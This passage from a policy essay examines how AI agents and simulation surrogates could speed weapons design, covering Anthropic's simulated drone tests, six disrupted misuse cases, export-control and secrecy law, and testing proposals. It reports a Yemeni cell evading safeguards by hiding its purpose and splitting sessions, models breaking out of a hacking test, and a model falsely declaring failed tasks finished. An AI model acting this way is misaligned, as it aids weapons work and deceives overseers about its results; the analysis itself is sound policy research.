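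Two further tests, on releasing a payload and on navigating with unreliable satellite signals, had broadly similar results. The best models handled the easy and medium versions but mostly failed at the hardest. Kimi K3 was much stronger on the easiest payload task, succeeding on 83% of flights, but did no better than Sonnet 5 when satellite signals were unreliable.

Anthropic acknowledges that the tests took place entirely in simulation, and writes that nothing substitutes for testing hardware that has to work on a battlefield. It also acknowledges that the simulated camera images are much simpler than real ones, which makes the task easier in some ways and harder in others, and that it did not measure uplift directly. Some groups can already get working flight software from other sources, so even a model with a high score could give them little uplift.

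The company argues that its results are a lower bound, because the models worked without the internet or a human partner to spot their errors. That is reasonable for what a model and a person could do together in the simulator, but less convincing for real weapons, since software that works in a simplified simulator often fails outside it.

Anthropic also has an interest in the results. It designed the test, ran it on its own models and a competitor's, and used the results to argue for protecting democracies' lead in AI chips and for more research on the safety of open-weight models. That is a reason for someone else to repeat the work. But the results hardly flatter Anthropic, since its own model was the most capable of the five at weapons engineering.

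Anthropic's safety policy names weapons development, but the company evaluates only AI research under it, so even a much higher score would not cross a threshold that requires the company to act. The company has still launched new classifiers to detect and block requests about weapons development and high-yield explosives, mainly in response to misuse it had already found.

### Six cases of misuse

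A companion report, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It includes six cases of conventional weapons work: three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen.

| Actor | Purpose | Outcome | Physics simulation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering cell in northern Yemen | A guided rocket and two missile programmes | Test-fired a rocket, apparently without success | Yes, of flight |
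| China-based actor, probably tied to a defence manufacturer | An anti-torpedo system for the Chinese navy | Wrote a specification and a proposal of over 200 pages | None reported |
| Freelance team in Russia | An autonomous swarm of attack drones | Tested software in simulation and loaded code onto real circuit boards | Yes, of the drones |
| China-based defence researcher | Planning electronic warfare and attacks on air defences | Built 12 versions of a software suite | Yes, of radar and jamming |
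| Procurement manager in Moscow | Buying goods with military uses despite European trade controls | Drafted tenders and approached suppliers through other countries | None reported |
| China-based intelligence writer | Studying foreign directed-energy weapons and their suppliers | Wrote briefings for senior officials | None reported |

Anthropic banned the accounts it could link to each case. It reports no evidence that the Yemeni cell put a working weapon into service, and it describes no use in combat in the Russian team's case. The identifications are Anthropic's own assessments, and in several cases it could not confirm who employed the people involved.

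Three of the six therefore involved physics simulation. All three used conventional simulation, and none of the write-ups mentions a surrogate. The Russian team did train a neural network, but to recognise objects in images rather than to replace a simulation.

There are at least two possible reasons for this. Surrogates might not have helped much, since simulating the flight of a small drone takes little computing. Or Anthropic might not have noticed them, since it sees only what people type into Claude or let Claude do. Somebody fitting a surrogate on their own machines might ask Claude for help with a few lines of ordinary code, or not ask at all.

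The sample as a whole has a similar bias, because Anthropic chose cases that were notable rather than typical and could choose only from those it had caught. More careful weapons programmes are therefore less likely to appear in the report. The China-based defence researcher was also running a separate AI model on an internal network, which Anthropic could not observe directly.

Even so, the cases are better evidence than most of what exists on AI and conventional weapons, because they record what people did rather than what experts expect. According to Anthropic, the people developing weapons already had relevant expertise and access to hardware, and they used Claude to build and refine the software. This fits the view of Bajema and Zarka's experts that AI accelerates competent groups more than it creates new ones. The Yemeni cell used Claude in place of human software engineers, running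 several copies at once in different roles. Its rocket test still appears to have failed, and within hours the cell asked Claude why.

The case also shows a weakness in relying on bans. Claude's safeguards blocked many of the cell's requests but not all of them, partly because the cell hid its purpose and split the work across separate sessions. By the time Anthropic closed the accounts, the cell had built a simulation toolkit that runs offline without Claude. A general-purpose model may have to help only once for someone to get a program they can keep using after a ban, and the same would be true of a surrogate built with a model's help.

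### Building, using and obtaining a surrogate

Anthropic's drone tests cover part of what the safety frameworks leave out. They provide public evidence that general-purpose models, working as agents, can write weapons software and improve it by running a simulator, though some models do this much better than others. The models tested include one with open weights, which no company can withdraw. The six cases show that people trying to build weapons want this kind of help.

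Building a surrogate differs from the drone tests, where the simulator is provided and each launch is quick and immediately shows whether the model missed. To build a useful surrogate, an agent has to decide which cases to simulate, keep a slow program running properly, fit the surrogate to the results and recognise when its predictions can't be trusted. It often gets no clear signal that it has gone wrong. Civilian researchers have tested AI agents on parts of this work, and Livermore's agents have built a surrogate for fusion. No safety test seems to have measured how well a commercial model does this work, or whether the open-weight models are close behind. The closest public result is Opus 5's small physics model, which Anthropic did not score separately.

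A tester would need to know whether a team with a surrogate reaches a sound design sooner than a team with a good conventional simulator. Hit rates and classifier accuracy don't measure this. For the states with the most to gain, a test should compare two expert teams, but published uplift tests have mostly compared novices.

Tests of a model's abilities cannot show whether someone could buy, download or steal an existing surrogate. Theft is plausible because a surrogate is only a file. In a case separate from the six, Anthropic describes hackers, whom it links to Russian state espionage, using AI throughout a campaign against Ukraine and its supporters. The hackers stole a complete software development kit for a drone's vision system, then spent several days working out how the product was made. Whether they could have stolen a company's surrogate depends on how well that company protects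 its files.

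## What export controls and secrecy law cover

Governments controlled weapons simulation by law long before anyone tested AI models for dangerous capabilities. Export controls, which also cover conventional weapons, require a licence to send listed goods, software or know-how abroad. The US Atomic Energy Act makes nuclear weapons design information secret. Both apply to specialised software, so they cover some surrogates that company frameworks and AI laws miss. But officials can decide who may have the software under these rules without finding out how much time it saves.

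### Where the control lists name simulation software

The United States has two main sets of export rules. The State Department enforces the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover everything on the US Munitions List. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which mainly cover dual-use items, meaning those with both civilian and military uses.

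The Munitions List addresses simulation most explicitly in its nuclear weapons category. As published on eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, the category covers tools that model the environments created by nuclear detonations, or the effects of those environments on equipment, structures and people. The Atomic Energy Act covers the design of the warhead itself.

For other weapons, the list usually covers simulators without naming them, because it also controls "technical data". eCFR's *Technical data* defines this as information required to design, test or modify a military item, plus software "directly related" to one. A missile maker's flight simulator would normally qualify, but general engineering principles taught at universities and information in the public domain would not.

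Commerce's dual-use list has entries for software specially designed to model missiles and their guidance systems, but those entries just refer exporters to the ITAR.

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), one of two international groups that set common standards for national export control lists, has 35 member states. Its *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) covers software specially designed for modelling, simulating or integrating the design of large missiles and drones (roughly those that can carry 500 kg for 300 km) and certain subsystems. Under a note to the entry, modelling includes aerodynamic and thermodynamic analysis, which many surrogates for hypersonic vehicles would perform. Small attack drones mostly fall outside this entry.

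The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states, covers conventional arms and dual-use goods. Its *Munitions List* (2022) includes software specially designed for military use and for modelling, simulating or evaluating weapon systems. A separate entry covers software for determining the effects of conventional, nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and is broader as written because it has no "specially designed" condition.

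| List | Simulation software it names | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| US Munitions List | Tools for nuclear detonation environments and their effects | None beyond the description |
| Commerce's dual-use list | Models of missiles and guidance systems | Refers exporters to the ITAR |
| MTCR annex | Models of large missiles and drones, and of certain subsystems | Specially designed for the purpose |
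| Wassenaar Munitions List | Models of military weapon systems | Specially designed for the purpose and for military use |
| Wassenaar Munitions List | Programs that determine weapons' effects | None beyond the description |

Neither group's list is law until members adopt it, and adoption can be slow. According to the *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025), the European Union's November 2025 update drew on the MTCR annex of March 2024, by then 20 months old.

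### When a surrogate inherits controls from its training data

None of these entries mentions surrogates. JD Supra's *ITAR & AI-Enabled Defense Technologies* (2026) treats it as an open question whether training data, model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and simulation environments count as technical data. Neither the State Department nor BIS seems to have published guidance on surrogates.

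The most useful legal analysis is *Regulating transfers of AI algorithms, training data and models*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). It explains that an AI model can be controlled as software or as technology, which here means the specific information needed to develop, produce or use a product. Software not named on a control list is generally controlled if it was specially designed or modified for a controlled item. Technology is controlled only if it is "required" to reach or exceed the item's controlled level of performance. States interpret these conditions differently.

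A weapons surrogate would probably meet the software condition more easily. If a contractor fits a surrogate to simulations of a long-range missile and uses it for nothing else, it looks specially designed. It is less clear that the surrogate is "required", because that term covers what makes a certain performance possible. A surrogate mainly saves time, and engineers could reach the same performance with the original simulator if they had longer.

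The EAR's definition of technology includes the word "models". Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) traces the word's inclusion to 1996 or earlier. A surrogate is closer than a chatbot to what engineers meant by a model at the time, but to be controlled it would still have to meet the EAR's definition of "required".

Controls on training data don't automatically apply to a surrogate trained on it. The data matters partly because it can show what the model is for. SIPRI points out that as developers select, structure and label a dataset, it increasingly reflects what they want the model to do. Many arms makers build their own datasets, which makes the purpose easier to establish. Basic machine-learning algorithms, by contrast, usually have too many uses to be controlled.

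On this reasoning, a surrogate fitted to runs of a free airflow simulator could be controlled if the runs were of a missile, even though the simulator isn't. A surrogate for a civilian wing could be uncontrolled even if a military program generated its training data, provided the surrogate doesn't reveal controlled information. Fine-tuning an uncontrolled physics foundation model on a few weapons simulations might produce a controlled copy.

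Governments can also control unlisted items because of what the buyer plans to do with them. SIPRI explains that these "catch-all" rules cover software and technology intended for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their delivery systems. For other military uses, they apply to destinations under a United Nations arms embargo. They therefore cover much more for a nuclear programme than for a maker of conventional bombs in a country without an embargo.

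### Restricted Data

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines Restricted Data as all data about the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, the production of nuclear material, or the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has declassified it. Restricted Data is classified from the moment it exists, whoever produces it, a principle known as "born secret". Other information is normally classified only when an official decides to classify it.

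A surrogate fitted to classified warhead simulations would almost certainly be Restricted Data, because anyone who could query it could recover some of their results. A surrogate that an outsider built without classified data would also be Restricted Data, at least in theory, if it captured how a warhead works.

The government has rarely applied the Act to privately produced information. One case is the classification of SILEX, a laser process for enriching uranium. Secrecy News, a Federation of American Scientists newsletter, first called it the only known case, but published a correction because the Energy Department's head of classification knew of at least one more, involving a similar laser technology. Both cases concerned producing nuclear material rather than designing weapons.

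In the best-known court case, which concerned weapons design, the government sued *The Progressive* magazine in 1979 to stop it from publishing an article by Howard Morland about the hydrogen bomb. Morland had worked from interviews and public sources, but the government argued that the article was dangerous because it combined concepts that nobody had published together. A judge granted a preliminary injunction. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information, so no higher court decided whether the Constitution allows the law to block such an article.

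### Whether the law reaches what an AI model writes

An AI model can combine public facts into something that nobody has published, as Morland did. In *AI "Born Secret"?*, Zhang and Henderson of Princeton argue that there is a "high chance" that a developer would be liable if its model did this with nuclear weapons information.

Secrecy law may treat a model differently depending on how people can access it. If users can reach it only through the developer's service, the developer can filter the answers, so perhaps only the answers would be secret. If anyone can download the weights and retrieve nuclear secrets from them, the weights themselves might be secret from the moment training put the information there.

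That seems right for a surrogate built around classified results, but the prediction about liability looks too confident. The Act punishes people who intend to injure the United States or have reason to believe that someone will use the data to do so. Zhang and Henderson reply that the judge in the *Progressive* case more or less assumed the defendants had such reason once the information looked harmful, and that AI companies have publicly warned about nuclear risks. But they acknowledge that the ruling isn't binding. A company that blocks nuclear questions and reports what gets through would also be a much less appealing target for prosecutors than one that ignored the problem.

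They also warn that the Act might override state laws on nuclear information from AI. They have in mind SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers liable for some harms. The legislature passed it in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. California's current law mainly requires disclosure and seems less likely to be overridden.

The ITAR raises a similar question for other weapons. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that the rules apply to information because of its content, whether an engineer or an AI model wrote it. The Law Reform Institute, the group behind the article, worked with an ITAR specialist to test models from four leading US developers. Using plain questions and no tricks, it got information from every model that would probably count as controlled in at least one weapons category. The testers didn't build anything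 to check that the information was correct, and they weren't trying to measure how capable the models were.

If this reading is right, the exporter is probably the company that runs the model, since the foreign user is the recipient. Civil penalties under these rules don't depend on intent, so a company might be liable even if a user tricked its model. It would be hard to comply, because the rules depend on a user's nationality and location, and users can lie about both. A reply that needs no licence for a Canadian in Canada might need one for a South African in the United States, and the law might forbid it altogether for a Russian in Russia.

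The exemption for published information would not always cover a model's output. Just Security argues that a model can create something new from scattered public facts, that some training data may not meet the legal definition of public, and that sending an answer to one person is not publishing it. The same reasoning could apply to the input files and programs that an AI agent writes for a weapons simulation.

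Both articles call for official guidance. Zhang and Henderson want government evaluations to cover AI systems that could reconstruct nuclear secrets by using tools, as an agent with a simulator might. They also ask whether secrecy is still the right approach if most people have access to a model that can reconstruct the secrets, and they suggest paying more attention to later steps towards a weapon.

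### What the rules leave out

Export controls apply when an item crosses a border or reaches a foreign person, so they do not cover a weapons laboratory using its own surrogate in its own country. The established nuclear powers can therefore do most of this work without a licence.

Published research is also mostly exempt. The Wassenaar list excludes technology in the public domain and "basic scientific research", and the EAR exclude most published software. These exemptions cover much of what a surrogate designer would read. They are well justified, since governments can't take back information that is already public, and tighter rules would hinder civilian science.

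Free airflow simulators such as OpenFOAM fall outside export controls on two grounds, because they are public and their developers didn't design them specially for weapons. Much the same applies to the *SuperWing* data and openly released physics models such as Walrus. Legal controls begin when somebody adapts such a model to a weapon, but that may happen on a private computer where no official can see it. According to SIPRI, authorities need specialised audits and digital forensics to detect and prove illegal software transfers, and some researchers may not realise that they are exporters.

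One country's rules also cannot stop work abroad. *Modeling and Design Software*, a chapter in an old handbook on the MTCR, lists 18 countries whose companies produced missile design software, including China and Israel, which are not members. The number is probably higher now. Other countries have their own export and secrecy laws, but an American licence requirement does not cover a surrogate that a foreign team builds with its own data and programs.

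The international groups work by consensus, and Russia belongs to both. In its account of 2025, SIPRI reports that Russia vetoed several additions to the Wassenaar lists, and that a growing number of states, along with the EU, adopted the blocked controls themselves. Wassenaar members still agreed on some changes that December, according to the Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). To control surrogates, states would need Russia's consent to a new list entry or would have to adopt the control themselves.

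### The withdrawn rule on model weights

In January 2025, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which controlled exports of advanced chips and model weights. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that the weights entry covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, unless their developers had released the weights openly. The rule did not survive, but its threshold, like the compute thresholds in AI laws, would have excluded nearly all surrogates.

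The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the AI Diffusion Rule, saying it "would have stifled American innovation" and burdened companies. For some time afterwards, the Commerce Department didn't enforce the rule. *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026), an article in an investment newsletter, reports that the department has now formally repealed it. The US therefore no longer has a specific export control on the weights of general-purpose models, although the older rules still apply to weights that contain controlled information.

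### The June 2026 order on two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, including foreign employees at its US offices, could use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). It could not block only foreign users in that time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

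The reported reason was hacking, not weapons simulation. A US company had told officials that researchers could get past Fable's safeguards and use the model to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic considered the problem minor and common to other models.

On 26 June Commerce exempted some trusted organisations and their foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5. On 30 June it ended the order for both models (Digital Policy Alert, *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*, 2026). The legal claim behind the order could still matter for surrogates.

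Lutnick's letter treated access to a model over the internet as an export. Mayer Brown notes that BIS had taken the opposite view of cloud software in opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, and that Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the letter's claim weak because a user never sees the model's weights or source code. The government could reply that users can copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers to a huge number of questions. The essay finds this unconvincing because people can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, with difficulty, yet giving the program to a foreigner in the United States does not count as an export.

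The copying argument seems stronger for surrogates than for large language models. A surrogate gives simple numerical answers in a fraction of a second, so someone with enough access could much more easily fit a good copy of it over a limited range. Its individual answers might also be controlled technical data if they concern a missile, whether or not access to the surrogate counts as an export.

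On 23 June, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Commerce justified a restriction on foreigners everywhere with a rule about military intelligence users in particular countries, such as China and Russia, and Mayer Brown calls that use of the rule unprecedented.

Commerce had sent letters like Lutnick's before. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the department can privately tell a company that it needs a licence for activities that might contribute to weapons of mass destruction, and has often done so for chip exports to China. Commerce could presumably do the same for a surrogate that a US company wanted to sell to a suspicious buyer, even if the surrogate wasn't on any control list. Officials would first have to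 know about the sale, and the public might never hear of the letter.

### The November 2026 rule on remote computing

A new BIS rule on remote access to advanced chips took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence for chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies based in China, Macau or other places under a US arms embargo (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). BIS (2026) said the rule is meant to prevent the use of data centres in third countries to get round existing chip restrictions.

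The rule could make it harder for a Chinese company to rent enough chips for a very large physics model. It will probably make little difference to narrow surrogates, which need far fewer chips. The rule regulates chips and the data centres that use them, so it does not settle whether letting a foreigner query an AI model is itself an export.

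## How testing could be extended, and the case against it

Export licences and secrecy rules control who may have weapons software, but finding out how much AI helps weapons designers requires testing. Civilian engineering benchmarks, classified tests, controlled trials and inventories of specialised models could all contribute, though none of these existing methods was designed to measure how much surrogates speed up weapons design. The civilian benchmarks are the easiest to run, while the classified tests would come closest to measuring that effect.

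### Civilian engineering benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Several recent benchmarks have AI agents simulate ordinary things such as cars, pumps and bubbles. They test whether a general-purpose model can do the set-up and analysis that would otherwise require a specialist. Universities and AI companies can run them without secret information.

Shi and Zhang (2026), in *What Do CAE Simulation Agents Really Need Beyond a Generic Harness?*, compared general coding agents with agents built for simulation. On FoamBench, a set of 110 fluid problems, the best coding agent succeeded on 96.4%, compared with the 88.2% that a specialised agent's developers had reported for it. The coding agent's score fell to 80.9% without the simulation program's tutorials. Anyone who can use a leading model and read the public tutorials therefore has most of what the specialised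 agent offers.

FoamBench's developers adapted its problems from those same tutorials, so a high score mostly shows skill at varying published examples. Yin and colleagues wrote 100 harder tasks and checked whether each simulation ran, was numerically sound and gave an acceptable final answer. Their own agent ran 72 to the end but passed all three checks on only six, while three rival agents passed all three on none.

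| Benchmark | Tasks scored | What counts as success | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FoamBench, run by Shi and Zhang | 110 | Computed flow close to a reference | 96.4% |
| FoamBench with 16 harder cases, run by Yin and colleagues | 126 | All three checks | 41.3% |
| ExtFoamBench, by Yin and colleagues | 100 | All three checks | 6% |
| FEABench, run by Shi and Zhang | 15 | Requested number within 10% | 33.3% |

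Scores depend heavily on the scoring rule. The specialised agent with the reported 88.2% is a version of Foam-Agent, which scored 4% when Yin and colleagues ran it on the 126 cases with stricter scoring. The scoring explains only part of the drop, because they also used a different language model and a newer simulation program.

*EngiWorld* (Gao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven leading models on 306 tasks in professional engineering software. Claude Opus 5 scored highest, with 44.7 out of 100. Only six of 168 runs succeeded on tasks that required passing files between several prescribed programs. But four of the engineering problems also had a version that let the models choose their own software, and 13 of 28 runs succeeded on that version, compared with none of 28 on the prescribed one. A weapons engineer who only wants the answer would not prescribe the programs, so the low success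 rate partly understates what the models can do.

The strongest models also fail in a way that favours expert users. GPT-5.6 Sol had declared the task finished in 87% of its failures.

Some benchmarks are already too easy. In *GPUPhysBench* (2026), two leading models wrote correct physics-simulation programs for all 50 tasks, so evaluators can learn little more about correctness from it. None of the models' programs ran even 5% faster than an expert's.

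None of these benchmarks seems to require an agent to fit a surrogate, and none seems to measure how much sooner a team finishes a design. Shi and Zhang ran each set-up only once, and one or two lucky results could change a score on a 15-task benchmark. A sharp rise in scores on the harder tasks would be a good reason to investigate further, but it would not show that a model helps anyone build a weapon.

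### Classified tests by laboratory staff

Staff at the US weapons laboratories could give a model realistic problems and recognise wrong answers. Their tests could show whether the model saves a weapons designer time, which no civilian benchmark can. The NNSA set a precedent when it red-teamed Claude for a year, though it was trying to extract dangerous information rather than measure how long engineering work took. For missiles and drones, the testers would probably need to come from the Defense Department.

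CSIS proposes that CAISI develop tests with both departments, the national laboratories and independent experts. The tests would compare what novices, experts, organisations and states can do with and without a model. Evaluators would report changes in speed, scale, reliability and concealment, and the physical obstacles that remain.

A result from Livermore might not apply elsewhere. Its staff have excellent simulation programs, test data and supercomputers. A model that runs those programs well could save them months but do little for a state without those resources. A model could also help a country with few specialists a lot, even if it added little at Livermore, which has plenty.

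The laboratories are also enthusiastic users of AI. The agency that publicly displayed Aires Tide would be judging how dangerous similar systems are, and it has reasons both to play up their power and to avoid restrictions on them. The Federation of American Scientists proposes cleared outside assessors, who would help with this conflict of interest, but the public would still have to trust the assessors.

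### Controlled trials of uplift

The best example of an uplift trial is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus. Half had only the internet, and the others could also use leading AI models with the safety classifiers switched off. AI had no significant effect on how many people finished the core sequence of tasks, which 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet group completed.

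AI may still have helped. The AI group got further through most of the steps, and a later analysis estimated the gain on a typical task at about 1.4 times, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial was also small for such a difficult task. Even if AI had doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would probably have missed the effect. An 80% chance of detecting it would have required roughly 250 people in each group.

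*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found a very different result on computer-based tasks, where access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Simulation is also done on a computer, so the uplift there is probably closer to this figure than to the laboratory result. Building and testing the weapon would be more like the laboratory work.

An engineering trial could show whether a team with AI reaches a sound civilian design sooner than an equally skilled team without it. A university or an independent research group could run one with industry engineers as participants. No such trial of expert simulation teams seems to be public. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* argues that researchers should start piloting expert trials now, because many serious threats involve experts and trials with experts will be much harder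 to design.

Trials are also slow. Hong and colleagues ran theirs from June to August 2025 and published in February 2026, when newer models were already available. GovAI recommends regular trials, ideally every six months, to check whether benchmark scores still predict what people can do. It says nobody yet knows whether trials overstate or understate AI's real-world effect.

A study's choice of outcome can also mislead. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a primary term because the word does not specify what a study measures. A simulation team using AI might examine ten times as many designs and still finish on the same day. Whether that counts as uplift depends on whether the researchers chose in advance to measure the number of designs examined or the time taken.

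### An inventory of specialised models

Benchmarks and trials of chatbots miss surrogates that other organisations build. In biology, RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, have tackled the same problem with the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools. Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, sets out the method in six steps:

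- Define categories of tool. There are eight, including protein engineering and vaccine design.
- Search for tools. The team found 1,131, from 76 countries.
- Shortlist the most advanced, which left 57 finalists from 24 countries.
- Map the landscape, including when and where developers released the tools.
- Assess each finalist's capabilities for misuse, its maturity and how easily people can get it.
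- Combine these into one score.

RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* reports that 13 of the 57 tools were rated "Red", meaning high concern, and 15 "Amber", meaning they needed case-by-case follow-up. The remaining 29 needed no immediate action. According to Zakaria, more than 60% of the Red tools were open source, so nobody can recall those.

The 57 tools are the most advanced in each category, not a random sample, so one cannot conclude from them that about a quarter of all biological AI tools are highly dangerous. The score ranks tools for closer study and does not measure what a person could do with one. RAND describes existing assessments as mostly static and descriptive. It is now building a continuously updated observatory with public summaries, detailed results for trusted government users, and a calculator that developers can use to assess their own tools.

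Nobody seems to have published an equivalent for engineering. A research institute with good engineers could probably compile one from papers and public code. It would list the available surrogates, physics foundation models and training datasets, who made them and who can download them. That would be an improvement, because compute thresholds exclude nearly all of them.

But the comparison with biology fails in the most important respect, because many of the most capable biological tools are public, while the surrogates closest to weapons are inside laboratories and arms companies. A public inventory would therefore contain mostly harmless models and could make the field look safer than it is. Only governments could list the classified models, and each government could list only its own.

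An inventory that treats each model separately could also miss what agents can do with those models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, reports that agents can already choose and operate several biological tools. It warns that agents may become able to approximate some functions of restricted tools using public papers and code. A small surrogate with a low score could pose more risk once an agent can retrain it for someone who lacks the expertise.

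### OpenAI's five criteria, applied

OpenAI's criteria apply to a general-purpose model's capabilities, so the relevant capability here is an agent's ability to build or use surrogates for weapons design. The assessment differs for an established nuclear power designing a new warhead and a smaller group developing missiles or drones.

Harm is more clearly plausible for the smaller group than for the nuclear power. People in Yemen and Russia have already used Claude to write and test weapons software, though none of the reported cases involved a surrogate. For the nuclear power, the path to harm runs from faster calculation to a new warhead, then to a rival's response and perhaps to war. Someone worried about arms racing would accept that path as plausible, but it is too indirect for someone who wants the model to lead directly to the harm.

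Civilian benchmarks can already measure part of this capability by scoring an agent's simulation work. A sceptic would say that an agent's skill at simulating a car body is too little evidence of what it could do in weapons design. OpenAI gives a similar reason for not tracking nuclear weapons.

Nuclear weapons easily meet OpenAI's severity threshold of thousands of deaths or grave injuries. Conventional weapons are harder to judge, because a single drone or missile would rarely cause that much harm, but thousands of them used in a war could. Readers will disagree about whether to count the harm from the whole war and how much of that harm to attribute to the model.

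The net new criterion compares the model with the tools of 2021. By that standard, the case that the model gives established nuclear powers something new is weak, because Livermore published its fusion surrogate in 2020 and the laboratories already had the specialists to build others. A small group without simulation engineers may gain something it could not have had in 2021, if the agent's results are reliable enough to use.

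Whether the last criterion, instantaneous or irremediable harm, is met depends on whether one counts from the explosion or from the model's help. An explosion does immediate harm, and nobody can undo the deaths. But a weapons programme usually takes years, during which other governments may detect it, negotiate or build defences. Someone who counts from the model's help could therefore reasonably say that the harm is neither immediate nor inevitable.

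Neither case clearly meets all five criteria. The nuclear case is weakest on novelty, and the conventional case is weakest on severity. This supports OpenAI's decision not to give nuclear weapons a tracked category on these grounds. But it is a poor reason to also leave conventional weapons out of the research categories, which exist for risks that a company cannot yet measure well.

### The case against a new category

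The most obvious objection is that states already have these tools. This is largely true of the United States, Russia and China, and testing commercial models would not take away their own surrogates. But the US weapons laboratories, which have some of the best simulation tools in the world, still licensed a commercial model for Aires Tide, presumably because they expected it to add something. The objection is also weaker for states that have scientists and a civilian nuclear industry but no nuclear weapons, where CSIS says AI could remove important obstacles.

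Critics can also point to the overlap between civilian and military engineering. Requests for simulation help often look the same in both, so AI companies that blocked them would mostly obstruct car makers, aircraft designers and students. This is a strong argument against blocking requests, but not against measuring what models can do, which doesn't hinder those users. However, once a model crosses a company's formal danger threshold, the company will feel pressure to restrict something.

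Detailed tests could spread dangerous knowledge too. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* gives an example from cybersecurity. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, was asked for a harder hacking benchmark based on unpublished software flaws. He said the company would have to buy information about the flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, competing with the Russian and North Korean governments. A realistic weapons benchmark could likewise become worth stealing.

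Testers can reduce this danger by using civilian tasks, which makes the tests less realistic, or by keeping the work classified, which limits public scrutiny. The biological index compromises by publishing totals without naming the finalist tools, according to *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* by Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues. This avoids giving people who might misuse the tools a list of what to obtain, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the scores. After OpenAI's models broke out of a hacking test in July 2026, CSIS also warned against perfectly reproducing classified networks or military systems in tests.

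The shortage of evaluators may be the best practical objection to extending testing. Some evaluators told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks with a model before release, often through a single connection with strict usage limits. Testing for weapons simulation would leave them less time to test for hacking and biology, where there is more evidence of danger from general-purpose models.

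Money is a smaller problem, at least for civilian benchmarks. At the average costs Gao and colleagues report, running all 306 tasks costs under $6,000 on Claude Opus 5 and about $13,500 on all seven models combined. Most of the effort goes into having experts write and check the tasks. GovAI likewise found that a shortage of skilled people, especially good operations staff, limits the number of trials more than cost does. University groups are already writing engineering benchmarks for their own reasons, so safety evaluators could start by running those on new models. A full programme of classified tests and expert trials is much harder to justify while staff are scarce.

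### Which decision each result should change

A test is worth its cost only if somebody would act differently because of the result.

| Result | Decision it should change |
|---|---|
| Agents improve sharply on hard civilian simulations | Whether to monitor for weapons work and commission closer tests |
| Cleared staff find that a model greatly speeds up weapons engineering | Whether to release the model, and with which safeguards |
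| A trial finds a large gain for experts but little for novices | Which users get full access |
| An inventory flags a specialised model | Whether its developer publishes the model, the training data or neither |

A high benchmark score alone should not delay a model's release, because the same skill is so useful to civilian engineers. It could justify monitoring for accounts that combine simulation work with signs of a military purpose. But a company can monitor only its own service, and people can run open-weight models elsewhere. The developer of an open-weight model has to weigh the risk before release, so a worrying classified test result should count for more.

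When experts gain the most from a model, controlling who can use it makes more sense than having it refuse everyone. NTI has proposed classifying biological AI tools by risk, setting tiers of access and checking that users are legitimate. A similar system for engineering could leave ordinary airflow models open and limit the few sensitive ones to verified users. But a government might well approve a weapons programme that another government fears.

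Usually, no one can control a specialised model after it is published. Its developer may be a university group with no safety staff, so a self-assessment tool like RAND's could be useful. Developers could also publish a paper without the trained model, or release a model limited to civilian shapes. Neither step would achieve much if the training data were public and a competent team could train a replacement in a day or two, as the *SuperWing* team did.

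AI companies should settle these responses before the results arrive. GovAI urges companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows that they urgently need them. Otherwise a company could discover days before a planned release that its model greatly helps weapons engineers, and have no agreed way to respond.
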